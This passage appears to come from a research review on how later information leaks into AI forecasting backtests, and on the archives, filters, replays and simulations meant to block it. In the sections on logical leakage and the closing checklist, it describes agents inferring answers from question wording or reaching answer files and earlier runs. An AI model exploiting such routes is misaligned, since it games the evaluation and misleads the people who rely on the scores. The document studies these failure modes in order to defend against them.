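Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured the effect on Metaculus questions. They told models to use only what they knew before 2023, then compared two of them on questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a stated training cutoff of September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.23 against 0.21. If the gap on those later questions reflects the models' real difference in forecasting ability, the extra months of training data improved DeepSeek's score by almost 0.09. That is more than three times the gap between superforecasters and the public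 in ForecastBench's first comparison.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal that it used later information. Li and colleagues checked the reasoning of three models trained to reason at length and found no reference to later events in 98.8% of cases. Yet those models scored 0.097 better on questions from their training period than on later ones, compared with 0.067 for the other six models.

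A gap of this kind can also appear without leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training cutoffs, so the training data could not contain the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, with gaps of up to 0.061. Models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff. Using methods that allow for this, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage around the cutoff in five models that a simple before-and-after comparison would have flagged. This objection applies less to the comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, because both models answered the same questions. Some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from recent background news instead of remembered outcomes, but the forecast date was the start of 2023, so that also counts as leakage.

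The cleanest comparison uses similar models trained from scratch on data that ends in different years. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve small models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. In a test on 61,000 sets of company headlines, training data that covered the outcomes added 0.264 percentage points of return per standard deviation.

Developers can also create this kind of leakage by training an agent on resolved questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and then has to forecast the earlier primary.

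### When a model's training ended

Test developers can keep a model from answering from memory by asking only about events after its training cutoff, but they have to know the cutoff date. Model makers publish these dates to warn users that answers may be out of date. The dates don't guarantee that the model learned nothing about later events.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated models' cutoffs independently. They asked the models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024, and looked for dates after which the answers became sharply worse. They also asked the models to state their own cutoffs.

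| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Dates when answers became worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

A model's own answer is not a reliable guide to its training cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B placed its cutoff two years before the measured date and nearly three years before the date its developer gives. Most of the differences between developers' stated dates and measured dates are harmless in a backtest, because the model's knowledge ended before the stated date. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the worrying case, because it seems to have known something about events up to seven months after its stated cutoff. Grok 3's one-month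 difference may be noise, because the test has only about seven questions per week.

Two drops in one model suggest that its knowledge became sparser in stages. *OracleProto* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's effective cutoff can also differ between sources and topics. A model might therefore have no information about one country's politics after a certain month but still have later football results. The documentation for FutureX's collection of past questions warns that newer models may already have learned the outcomes.

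Paleka and colleagues found a possible example of a model knowing about events after its stated cutoff, in a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15, which officials did not announce until November 8. This isn't conclusive, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October, and the model could have guessed the day.

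The release date is a safer bound, since a model can't learn from text that appears after its developer has finished training it. But developers can add later facts to the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Developers can also update a model after release if they offer it only online. FutureSearch says it has never seen such an update leak an outcome in its tests. Using the release date also shortens the already short period available for backtests.

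Some recent backtests use models released after the forecast date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses 287 questions with a forecast date of July 1, 2026, which is after the models' stated cutoffs but before most of the models were released. As a check, the researchers point out that without search the best model had a Brier Index of only 55.0, five points above a constant 50% forecast. The models therefore can't have remembered most of the answers, but some could have faintly remembered a few.

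### Pages that changed after their date

An agent that has no memory of an outcome may still find it on the web. The usual safeguard is to limit the search to pages dated before the forecast date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 searches, and the researchers collected about 100 pages that Google dated to before the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions.

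Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then read each page and scored any later information from 0 (nothing relevant) to 4 (the answer itself). A score of 3 meant major evidence. For example, if a question asked whether two countries would ratify a treaty, a page reporting that one of them had later ratified it would score 3.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages examined | 38,879 | 34,454 |
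| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a weak signal or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with at least one page giving major evidence or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Later information appeared on about 46% of the Google pages for questions opened in 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for questions opened in 2025. Website owners have had longer to change the older pages, which probably explains the difference.

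El Lahib and colleagues identify four ways in which later information got past the filter. Often someone had updated the page. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but now included launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with no later information in its text, but the page's list of related stories included one about a launch in December 2023.

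A page's own stated date can also be wrong. One page retrieved for a question about new NATO members gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A developer who checked both the page's date and Google's would still have accepted it.

Finally, a page can reveal an answer by what it leaves out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of their conflicts from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no such war, so an agent could reasonably infer that none had happened. The researchers never scored an omission above 3.

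Data can change later, as text can. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer show the original figures, so an agent forecasting as if it were 2000 could see numbers that investors at the time did not have.

El Lahib and colleagues tested how much such pages help by having gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. They chose questions for which Google had returned at least one page that gave the answer.

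| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Average Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No relevant later information (score 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak signal or more (2 to 4) | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Major evidence or the answer (3 or 4) | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| The answer only (4) | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The model scored barely better with clean pages than with no pages, and both scores were close to the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. With strongly leaking pages, its average score fell to 0.108 and its median score was 0.014, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 88%. The model did slightly better when it saw pages that gave the answer alongside pages with major evidence than when it saw the former alone, perhaps because it was less likely to misread or overreact to a single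 source.

The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 shows how much leakage can help, but it probably overstates how much date-filtered search inflates a typical score. The researchers selected questions whose answers had leaked, and gave the model the leaking pages without the dozens of other pages an agent would have to sort through.

The same model served as both judge and forecaster, so the two roles may share misreadings, as El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge. The judge also saw the correct answer to each question. If it mistakenly labeled an old page as a leak because the page happened to suggest that answer, the forecaster would probably find the page persuasive too. The judge agreed with human scores on 76% of the 134 pages that people also scored, counting 0 and 1 as the same score, and most disagreements were between neighboring scores.

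The figures of 41% and 55% are less certain than the number of pages suggests, because each question had about 100 pages and even a small error rate per page can affect many questions. If the judge wrongly decided that one page in 200 gave the answer, about 39% of questions would have at least one such page by chance. The judge also saw only selected passages from long pages, so it may have missed leaks elsewhere in them. The study covers two search engines and questions from one website, and the researchers did not test any remedies.

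Other research suggests that the problem occurs in practice, and not only with old questions. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions that were still open in September 2026. They repeated the searches with date filters after the questions had resolved. For up to 92% of the questions, the results now almost revealed the outcome. The markets had been due to close within two weeks, so a page can pick up an answer in very little time. For instance, a website can turn a preview of a sports match into a report of the result but keep the original date.

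In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) examined how much later information contributes to models' stated reasons. They split each explanation into separate claims, checked when each claim became public, and estimated how much it had moved the forecast. On 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models in the study, later information made up 16.7% to 18.5% of the reasoning, weighted by influence, when the models used date-filtered search. Without search, it made up 0.6% or less.

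On 1,942 older questions, whose outcomes the models could have learned in training, the share without search was 1.0% to 5.2%. Search therefore appears to be the larger source of leakage, but the method counts only what a model writes down. Li and colleagues' results suggest that models also benefit from memorized information they don't write down.

### How search engines rank old pages

Search rankings can hint at later events, even when the pages themselves have not changed since publication, because those events can push a page higher in the results. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, although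 the attack on the US Capitol did not happen until January 6, 2021. By contrast, a search for "June 18" returned ordinary results about the date.

This could help an agent without showing it anything false or anything written after the period. Paleka and colleagues also searched for "Yamal" with results limited to the first half of 2022. The top five included a fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old Barcelona player. An agent forecasting which young players would become stars could reasonably treat that as a sign of promise. A forecaster in 2022 would probably have had to look much harder to find the page.

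The text a search engine displays with each result can also reveal later information. Wang and colleagues withheld titles, snippets and dates from their agents because today's search engine generates them and they may reflect later events.

The size of the ranking effect is unclear. Paleka and colleagues give examples but no rate, and they describe some of the examples as strong hypotheses. Nobody can rerun Google as it was in 2018 to check. Saving old copies of pages doesn't solve the problem if a current search engine still chooses which copies the agent sees first. FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question while the question is open, but El Lahib and colleagues note that FutureSearch's original Bench to the Future test used live Google results to rank the saved pages.

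### Questions chosen or written afterwards

In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled the question, but she would not have turned 100 until 2026. An agent that knew it was taking a backtest in 2025 could therefore work out that the answer had to be No, because nobody could yet have confirmed a Yes. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage, which can occur even if the agent has no memory of the event and does no search.

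Knowing that a question has already resolved can also reveal that the answer is Yes. Halawi and colleagues' test used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A No could not be final until 2036, so the answer had to be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that test had resolved early in this way. They also judged at least 10% of the questions in PROPHET, another forecasting benchmark, trivial to answer for anyone who knew that the questions had resolved by August 2024.

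These shares are large enough to affect close comparisons. If an agent works out all the answers to such questions, where it would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.20, its overall score improves by about 0.008 when these questions make up 3.8% of the test and by 0.02 when they make up 10%. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any published result depended on logical leakage. But agents may differ in how well they exploit such clues, so the leakage could change their ranking as well as their scores.

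Questions written after the event have a different bias. For the Daily Oracle benchmark, a language model turns news articles into forecasting questions. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Reporters rarely write about events that don't happen, so a forecaster who knows where the questions come from should lean heavily toward Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they acknowledge that this is subjective.

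To measure how well such clues predict the answers, they trained a small language model from 2021 on only the questions, without news. It answered up to 80% of Daily Oracle's later questions correctly. Their paper gives this figure for yes-or-no questions in one place and for four-option questions in another, so guessing would have scored either 50% or 25%. When they generated new four-option questions with a better model and better prompts, accuracy was still 55%. On human-written yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%, the same method scored 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold.

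Writing questions from the news also leaves out some questions. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters soon stop covering it, so a question writer working from later articles is unlikely to ask about its third-quarter revenue. Someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked, and the answer would have been zero. A backtest built this way therefore contains too few failed companies, and an agent that is too optimistic about struggling businesses gets a better score than it deserves.

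Newer benchmarks have reduced these biases but not eliminated them. For regularly published statistics and company results, Wang and colleagues set the threshold in each question by a fixed rule that uses only figures published before the forecast date. But they report that some questions in their first release were written with the outcomes visible.

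## Ways to keep later information out of a test

Later information can reach a forecast through the model's training data, the pages the agent reads or the wording of the question. Test builders have six main ways to prevent this, but each either leaves one of these paths at least partly open or deprives the agent of something that real forecasters have.

| Method | What it blocks | What can still leak | What it gives up |
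|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copies of the web | Pages edited after the forecast date | Training data, search rankings | Pages that nobody saved |
| Filtered live search | Pages that the filter recognizes as late | Training data, search rankings, missed pages | Some legitimate forecasts |
| Day-by-day replay | Late pages and late rankings | Training data, question wording | Sources outside the archive |
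| Hidden names and dates | Direct recall of the event | Stories the model recognizes anyway | Background knowledge, web research |
| Models trained up to a date | Memory of outcomes | Pages the model looks up | Ability |
| Simulated worlds | Any record of the outcome | Knowledge of how the simulator works | Realism |

### Saved copies of the web

The most direct way to protect a page from later edits is to save it before the event. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues built a backtest this way at FutureSearch (*Bench to the Future*, 2025). While a question is open, research agents collect everything they can find about it, mostly news but also datasets, government filings and analysts' reports. After the question resolves, another agent answers it using only the saved pages.

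*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. Its 1,417 questions date from October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. Each has an average of about 10,100 saved pages. FutureSearch wrote the questions before the outcomes were known, so hindsight could not affect the wording. The researchers dropped 82 of the original 1,499, including some whose outcomes were knowable before the question was posed. The third version had 1,515 yes-or-no questions and 392 numeric ones when Epoch AI described it, and has since grown.

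FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the company can test a change to an agent on all 1,907 questions within hours, for about $2,000. Because the old and new versions of the agent answer the same questions, the company can measure a difference of 0.010 in their scores to within about 0.003.

FutureSearch's system, RetroSearch, gives agents saved pages that don't change, but it finds them through a live search, so the search results do change. When an agent enters a query, RetroSearch gets Google results from a live search service and removes any page without a saved copy. A simple language model then writes a new summary of each remaining page from its saved text, so the summaries can't reveal later events. However, the pages and their order still come from today's search engine, and this can hint at later events, as in Paleka and colleagues'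 examples.

Even the number of search results could be a clue to whether an event happened. If it did, today's top results may be mostly reports of it, which RetroSearch removes, leaving a short list. If it didn't, older pages may fill the list. El Lahib and colleagues say the original test's researchers acknowledged that live rankings could bias the results. El Lahib and colleagues still recommend saved copies.

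A saved collection can also lack a page the agent needs. Liptay and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers can't tell whether the important evidence was missing, the question was too hard for the agent, or an unlikely event happened.

Some evidence suggests that the collections are good enough for typical research. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) found that agents using RetroSearch performed about as well as agents on the live web on 89 research tasks. But an average can hide a disadvantage for unusual agents. An agent that looks for obscure local sources might find them on the live web but not in a collection that other agents assembled.

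Saved pages also don't prevent a model from using later information it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, with a training cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge on the second version's questions. The same concern applies to Claude Opus 5, the best single model on the third version, because its training cutoff is May 2026 and the forecast dates are in late April and May.

FutureSearch therefore looked for signs that Opus 5 already knew the outcomes:

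- The model could not name the winners of five events in May 2026, including the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision.
- Its lead over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff.
- It gave fewer near-certain forecasts than most of the other models.
- In its largest wins, every important source it cited predated the forecast date.

The second check is the most convincing, because it could reveal a memory that affects forecasts even if the model can't state it. The quiz had only five questions, and the check on cited sources is weaker because Li and colleagues found that models rarely mention later events in their reasoning. FutureSearch also can't rule out that Opus 5 searched more effectively because it knew more about that spring's news. This would be legitimate knowledge, but it would complicate comparisons with models whose training ended up to a year earlier.

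### Filtering today's web

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* describes a system that lets the agent search today's web but has a second language model check everything before the agent sees it. The second model receives the question, the forecast date and the correct answer. It removes anything that states or strongly implies the answer, whatever its date, and anything clearly dated after the forecast date. For a question about a soccer match between Coventry and Leicester, it removed a result headed "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" and an interview from two days after the match. Wang and colleagues also screen live search results in their 287-question backtest and combine them with an offline archive.

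The filter needs the answer because checking dates alone misses some leaks. A web page of Apple's past share prices can keep the same address and listed date while a new row is added every trading day. Asked for Apple's highest price on January 23, 2026, GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs without the filter. With the filter, it gave $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40.

A page with no clear date stays unless it reveals the answer. This keeps useful background material, but it also lets through later information that doesn't give the answer itself. On a question about Japan's Nikkei index, the agent copied another day's closing value from an undated LinkedIn post. That post misled the agent, but another undated page could just as easily help it.

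Giving the filter the answer biases it against articles that forecast correctly. One question was whether *Bugonia* would be nominated for the Oscar for best picture. Two days before the announcement, *Variety* published its predictions, which included the film. The filter blocked the article because it strongly implied the correct answer, although any forecaster could have read it at the time. If the film had not been nominated, the same article would have pointed to the wrong answer, and there would have been no reason to block it.

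Filtering can therefore leave the agent with worse evidence than people had before the event. Suppose 80% of the published predictions for a set of questions are correct, and the filter removes half of the correct ones but none of the wrong ones. Only two-thirds of the remaining predictions are then correct. Blocking can also hint at the outcome, because the system notifies the agent when it restricts a page. An agent that already knows what an article predicted could take the restriction as confirmation that the prediction was correct.

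The researchers accept some overblocking because a single missed leak can reveal the answer, whereas an agent that loses a harmless page can usually find similar evidence elsewhere. In the *Bugonia* case, the agent found other critics' predictions and the results of earlier awards. This argument is weaker when only one specialist has published a good forecast.

*Time Machine* measured its filter's errors by labeling 150 search outputs and 150 web pages without reference to the filter's decisions. The filter missed 2 of the 26 search outputs it should have blocked and none of the 41 pages. One of the missed outputs named the film that answered a box-office question. The filter also blocked 14 of the 109 safe pages. At 2 misses per 150 searches, and if misses are independent, an agent that makes 20 searches per question would see at least one missed leak on nearly a quarter of questions. This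 estimate is rough because it rests on only two misses.

On 61 past FutureX questions, the filter lowered five models' scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. GPT-5.4's score, for example, fell from 64 to 33. The drop somewhat overstates the effect of leakage, because overblocking also lowers scores. Even with filtered search, GPT-5.4 scored much higher than the 15 it got with no tools.

The filtered scores had a correlation of 0.92 with live FutureX scores from one week in May 2026. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the 11 data points come from only five systems, three of which appear three times each. Four of the five also use the same underlying model, GPT-5.4. With five independent points, a correlation of 0.92 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.99. The filtered scores could also all be too high or too low and still correlate strongly with the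 live scores.

### Replaying the news one day at a time

In a replay, the agent moves through a past period one day at a time. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) starts its agents on December 24, 2025, with 330 open questions and about 7.1 million older news articles. An agent can search the articles and submit or revise forecasts, and it chooses when to move to the next day. The environment then adds that day's articles and reveals the answers to any questions that have resolved. By the end of March 2026, it has added about 244,000 articles.

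The articles come from Common Crawl, which saves copies of web pages and records when it saved them, so later edits to a page don't affect the saved copy. Goel and colleagues had first tried a commercial search service, Brave, with a date filter. With the simulated date set to January 30, Brave returned a page dated January 9 that listed all three medalists in an Olympic ski race held in February.

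Goel and colleagues also block other ways for the agent to get later information. The agent runs in an isolated environment that can connect only to the model's provider. It can't use web search or download pages with code, and it can open article folders only up to the current simulated date. It also can't see the question database or files from other runs. The search tool ranks articles partly with a language model that finished training in mid-2025, before any of the events, so that model can't favor articles based on what later became important. This avoids the ranking problem in FutureSearch's system.

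The agents' results give little sign of widespread leakage. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, gave the highest probability to the correct answer on about 25% of questions. On 229 of the 330 questions, none of the four leading models ended with the correct answer as its top choice. When the researchers stopped adding new articles, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell to 17.9%, so the daily news helped.

The questions are the weaker part of the design, because a language model wrote them from Al Jazeera articles published after the start date. For example, the question of who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister suggests that someone will be. DeepSeek V4 Pro often put probability on answers such as "no new appointment" and lost points for it. An agent that knew how the researchers made the questions could safely ignore such answers, even though they are sensible to consider in advance.

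Some answers were also public before the test began. One draft question asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United States in April 2026 over the spread of measles. The official announcement that it was Mexico came in January, but according to a check by GPT-5.5 with web search, a careful reader could have worked this out by November 2025. The researchers discarded the question and checked the others for the same problem.

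The replay's main drawback is its narrow range of sources. Goel and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's forecasts on the Nepal question slightly lagged the prediction market Polymarket, and they note that the archive has no social media posts.

### Hiding names and dates

Researchers can also try to disguise a past event so that the model doesn't recognize it. Wang and colleagues, who ran the World Cup test, replaced names and dates in accounts of 25 real events for an earlier benchmark, SocietyBench. The benchmark depends on the model being unable to match the altered story to its memory, which they call its "single largest assumption."

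This assumption is hard to meet, because the facts that make an event worth forecasting often identify it. Calling Kodak "Company A" would hide very little if the account still described an old film manufacturer that announced plans for a large government loan to make drug ingredients during a pandemic. Removing those details would hide the company better but also remove the evidence needed for a forecast. An agent also cannot research a disguised event on the web, so the method mainly tests reasoning from a supplied text.

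Wang and colleagues propose their live World Cup test as a check on the assumption. They argue that if both tests show the same strengths and weaknesses, the disguise did no harm. But the two tests differ in subject and format as well as in whether the model sees real names. A better check would take events from after a model's training cutoff and give it the same events with and without names. Any difference between the two sets of forecasts would show how much the disguise affects them.

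### Models trained only on older text

FutureSearch credits the AI researcher Owain Evans with a proposal to train a model only on text from 2019 or earlier and ask it to forecast later events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The training data would contain nothing about how those events turned out, so backtests could cover many years instead of a few months.

DatedGPT, the set of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, is the best current example. They are well suited to measuring leakage but much less suited to showing how well today's best systems forecast, because a small model may fail at reasoning that a large one can do. FutureSearch says that going back even one generation of commercial models causes a drastic loss of quality.

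Training a large model for each forecast date would be very expensive, and an early cutoff leaves less text to learn from. Developers would also have to check the examples they use in later stages of training, since recently written ones can contain information from after the cutoff. Even a model with no later information in its training data would need an archive free of such information if it were allowed to search.

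### Simulated worlds

A simulated world avoids the problem altogether because its future doesn't exist until someone runs the program. Lee and colleagues generate the worlds privately, so no web page or training set can contain the outcomes, and nobody has to trust a stated training cutoff. Their larger study tested 24 models in three simulators.

| Simulator | Subject | Starting points | Forecast period |
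|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | Cities with no human player | 15 cities, each paused at years 20 and 30 | 3 to 10 game years |
| Freeciv | Five competing civilizations | 8 games paused at turn 60 | To turns 90 to 210 |
| Starsim | Epidemics among 5,000 simulated people | 4 regions paused at day 20 | To day 40 or 60 |

The models read a report on each world up to the pause and then forecast what would happen. For events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, 17 of the 24 models beat a formula based on how often the same things happened in other cities in Micropolis, but none did in Freeciv.

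Simulations can also test forecasts that no one can ever fully check in the real world. In Starsim, the researchers asked how many people would be infected if a quarter, half or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. They ran each epidemic with and without the vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine.

In Freeciv, the researchers first asked for a forecast, then revealed a true fact about the later turns and asked again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than 0.05, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move them, so their average accuracy across all questions did not improve.

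Skill at forecasting a game may have little to do with skill at forecasting the real world. Lee and colleagues report that their ranking of models correlates at 0.90 with FutureEval's and 0.86 with Prophet Arena's, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench's. The first two correlations are as high as those between real-world forecasting tests, but they may mostly reflect the models' general capability.

Results also depend on the simulator. For moderately likely events, the correlation between models' scores and their general capability was 0.80 in Micropolis but 0.18 in Freeciv. A developer who tested agents in only one of these games could reach a very different conclusion about which models forecast well than one who tested them in the other.

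The models set their 75th percentiles too low both in Freeciv and on real data, which is more direct evidence of realism. Outcomes should exceed a 75th percentile no more than 25% of the time, but in Freeciv they exceeded it 55.8% of the time at 150 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues then had 28 models forecast measles cases in US states, using records from 1928 to 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 82.3% of the time.

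Leakage probably doesn't explain the measles result, because remembering the records should have improved the forecasts. But both tests involve quantities that often grow quickly after the forecast date. The models may share a tendency to underestimate growth, and we could infer little from that about how they forecast elections or court rulings.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators are simpler than the real world and that the models' training data probably included descriptions of them. The models had no web access, so the test leaves out research, which is much of an agent's work on a real question. Simulated worlds are therefore best for studying how models handle probabilities, while testing how agents find and weigh evidence still requires real events.

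### Judging a backtest result

Readers can check most of the following from a benchmark's paper and published data.

- **Model dates.** Check whether the developer released the model before the events. If not, look for a comparison of several models on the same questions, split by when the questions resolved.
- **Score without search.** A score close to that of a simple base-rate formula makes widespread memory of the outcomes unlikely, though the model may still remember a few.
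- **Question writing.** Questions written before the outcome are safer. If the researchers wrote them from later news, check whether the wording reveals that something happened, and whether the set includes events that failed to occur.
- **Page dates.** A copy saved before the event is good evidence of what was public. A date printed on the page or supplied by a search engine is not.
- **Search ranking.** Find out whether a current search engine chooses or orders the pages, even if the pages themselves are old.
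- **Filter errors.** A filter should come with error rates for both missed leaks and wrongly blocked pages. If it receives the answer, expect it to remove some correct forecasts.
- **Other routes.** An agent that can run code may be able to reach the internet, the answer file or the results of earlier runs unless the researchers block access.
- **Surprising outcomes.** If one agent is repeatedly confident and right about unlikely events where all the others are wrong, someone should check those cases individually.
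- **Size of the lead.** If an agent with an average Brier score of 0.13 learns the answers to a typical 5% of the questions, its score improves by about 0.0065. The top two entries on Bench to the Future 3 are only 0.005 apart.
- **Live results.** Check whether the same agent also does well on questions that are still open. This matters most if its developers tuned it on the backtest. FutureSearch, for example, develops its agent on its own benchmark, but the agent also came second of 284 entrants in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament for bots.

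## Which abilities produce a good forecasting score

Even when a test keeps out all later information, its score reflects several abilities. An agent may do well because its model learned a lot about the subject in training, because it found the right article, because it weighed the evidence sensibly, or because its developers averaged several runs. To separate these effects, researchers change one thing and keep the questions the same. Otherwise, differences in question difficulty could obscure the effect of the change. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that question difficulty explained 62% of the variation in scores on a set of ForecastBench questions.

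### With and without search

FABENCH, a 287-question backtest that Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, tests the same models on the same questions with and without search. Language-model agents wrote 254 of the questions, and the other 33 came from Polymarket. The full set covers nine subjects, including finance, health, sports and weather, and every question has a forecast date of July 1, 2026. One asks whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the first quarter's initial estimate of 0.6%.

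Eight models answered under four conditions: with no tools, with a saved archive, with screened web search, and with both the archive and search. When they had tools, they could make up to 100 searches and page reads in total per question.

The archive holds about 20.1 million English news pages that Common Crawl saved between September 2025 and the forecast date. It also includes 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before that date. A keyword search ranks the pages using only statistics from the archive, so later events can't raise a page's rank, and the same search always returns the same results.

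The archive lacks many company and government pages, so the system also sends the agent's search to a live search engine. It opens each result and passes the text to a reviewer, which is another language model. The reviewer receives the page and the forecast date, but not the question or the answer. It first removes menus, advertisements and lists of recommended stories. It then checks whether everything left could have been public before July 1, and can run a few searches to settle a doubtful date. If the page contains later information or its timing is still unclear, the system withholds the whole page. The system also blocks prediction-market sites.

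The reviewer withheld 16% of about 302,600 pages. As a check, it reviewed 3,087 pages again with more time to reason and found later information on 14 (0.5%) that it had passed the first time. The searches of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, returned about 250 pages per question, so on average about one of them would contain later information, though not necessarily about the question. The results from the archive alone are therefore the safest from such leaks.

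The table shows each model's Brier Index, where higher is better. The last column gives the number of pages the agent opened per question when it had both sources.

| Model | No tools | Archive | Screened web | Both | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 3.2 |
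| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 0.6 |

Search improved every model's score in every condition. With both sources, the average gain was 3.4 points. The archive alone gave about four-fifths of that gain, so leaks from the web can't explain most of it. The improvement is modest in absolute terms; GPT-6 Astra's Brier score, for example, fell from about 0.209 to 0.173. Because 62% of the answers were Yes, a forecaster who said 62% every time would have scored 51.5 on the index, slightly better than two of the models did without tools, but nobody could have known that percentage in advance.

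Agents forecast no better with both sources than with one. Wang and colleagues compared each forecast made with both sources to the same model's forecasts from each source alone. It was better than both single-source forecasts in 32% of cases, worse than both in 32%, and in between in the rest. A third forecast from either source alone would produce much the same pattern, so the agents don't seem to have recognized which source was more useful for a given question.

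The benefit also varied by subject. Search added an average of 6.3 points on technology questions, where a company's own announcement often answers the question, but lowered the score by 0.7 points on geopolitics, where much of the coverage was probably commentary and competing predictions. These differences are uncertain because there were only 27 technology questions and 15 on geopolitics.

### Knowledge and research

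Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's rank depends more on how much research it does than on what it knows. Across the eight models, the gain from search had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of pages opened and 0.24 with accuracy without tools.

However, both figures concern the gain, while a leaderboard ranks models by their final score. The published results imply that the final score correlates more strongly with accuracy without tools (about 0.79) than with pages opened (about 0.57). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools. It opened less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points, but finished within a point of the leader. Kimi K3 gained 5.8 points and still finished just behind Claude Opus 5.5.

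Eight models are also very few for a correlation. The 95% interval around 0.24 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, and the one around 0.83 from about 0.3 to 0.97. Part of the first result may be an artifact, since a model that scored low without tools through bad luck would appear to gain more from search. The second correlation, between pages opened and gain, was about 0.88 with only the web but about 0.56 with only the archive. GPT-6 Astra gained 3.2 points from the archive while opening 0.4 pages per question, perhaps because the search results showed the beginning of each article.

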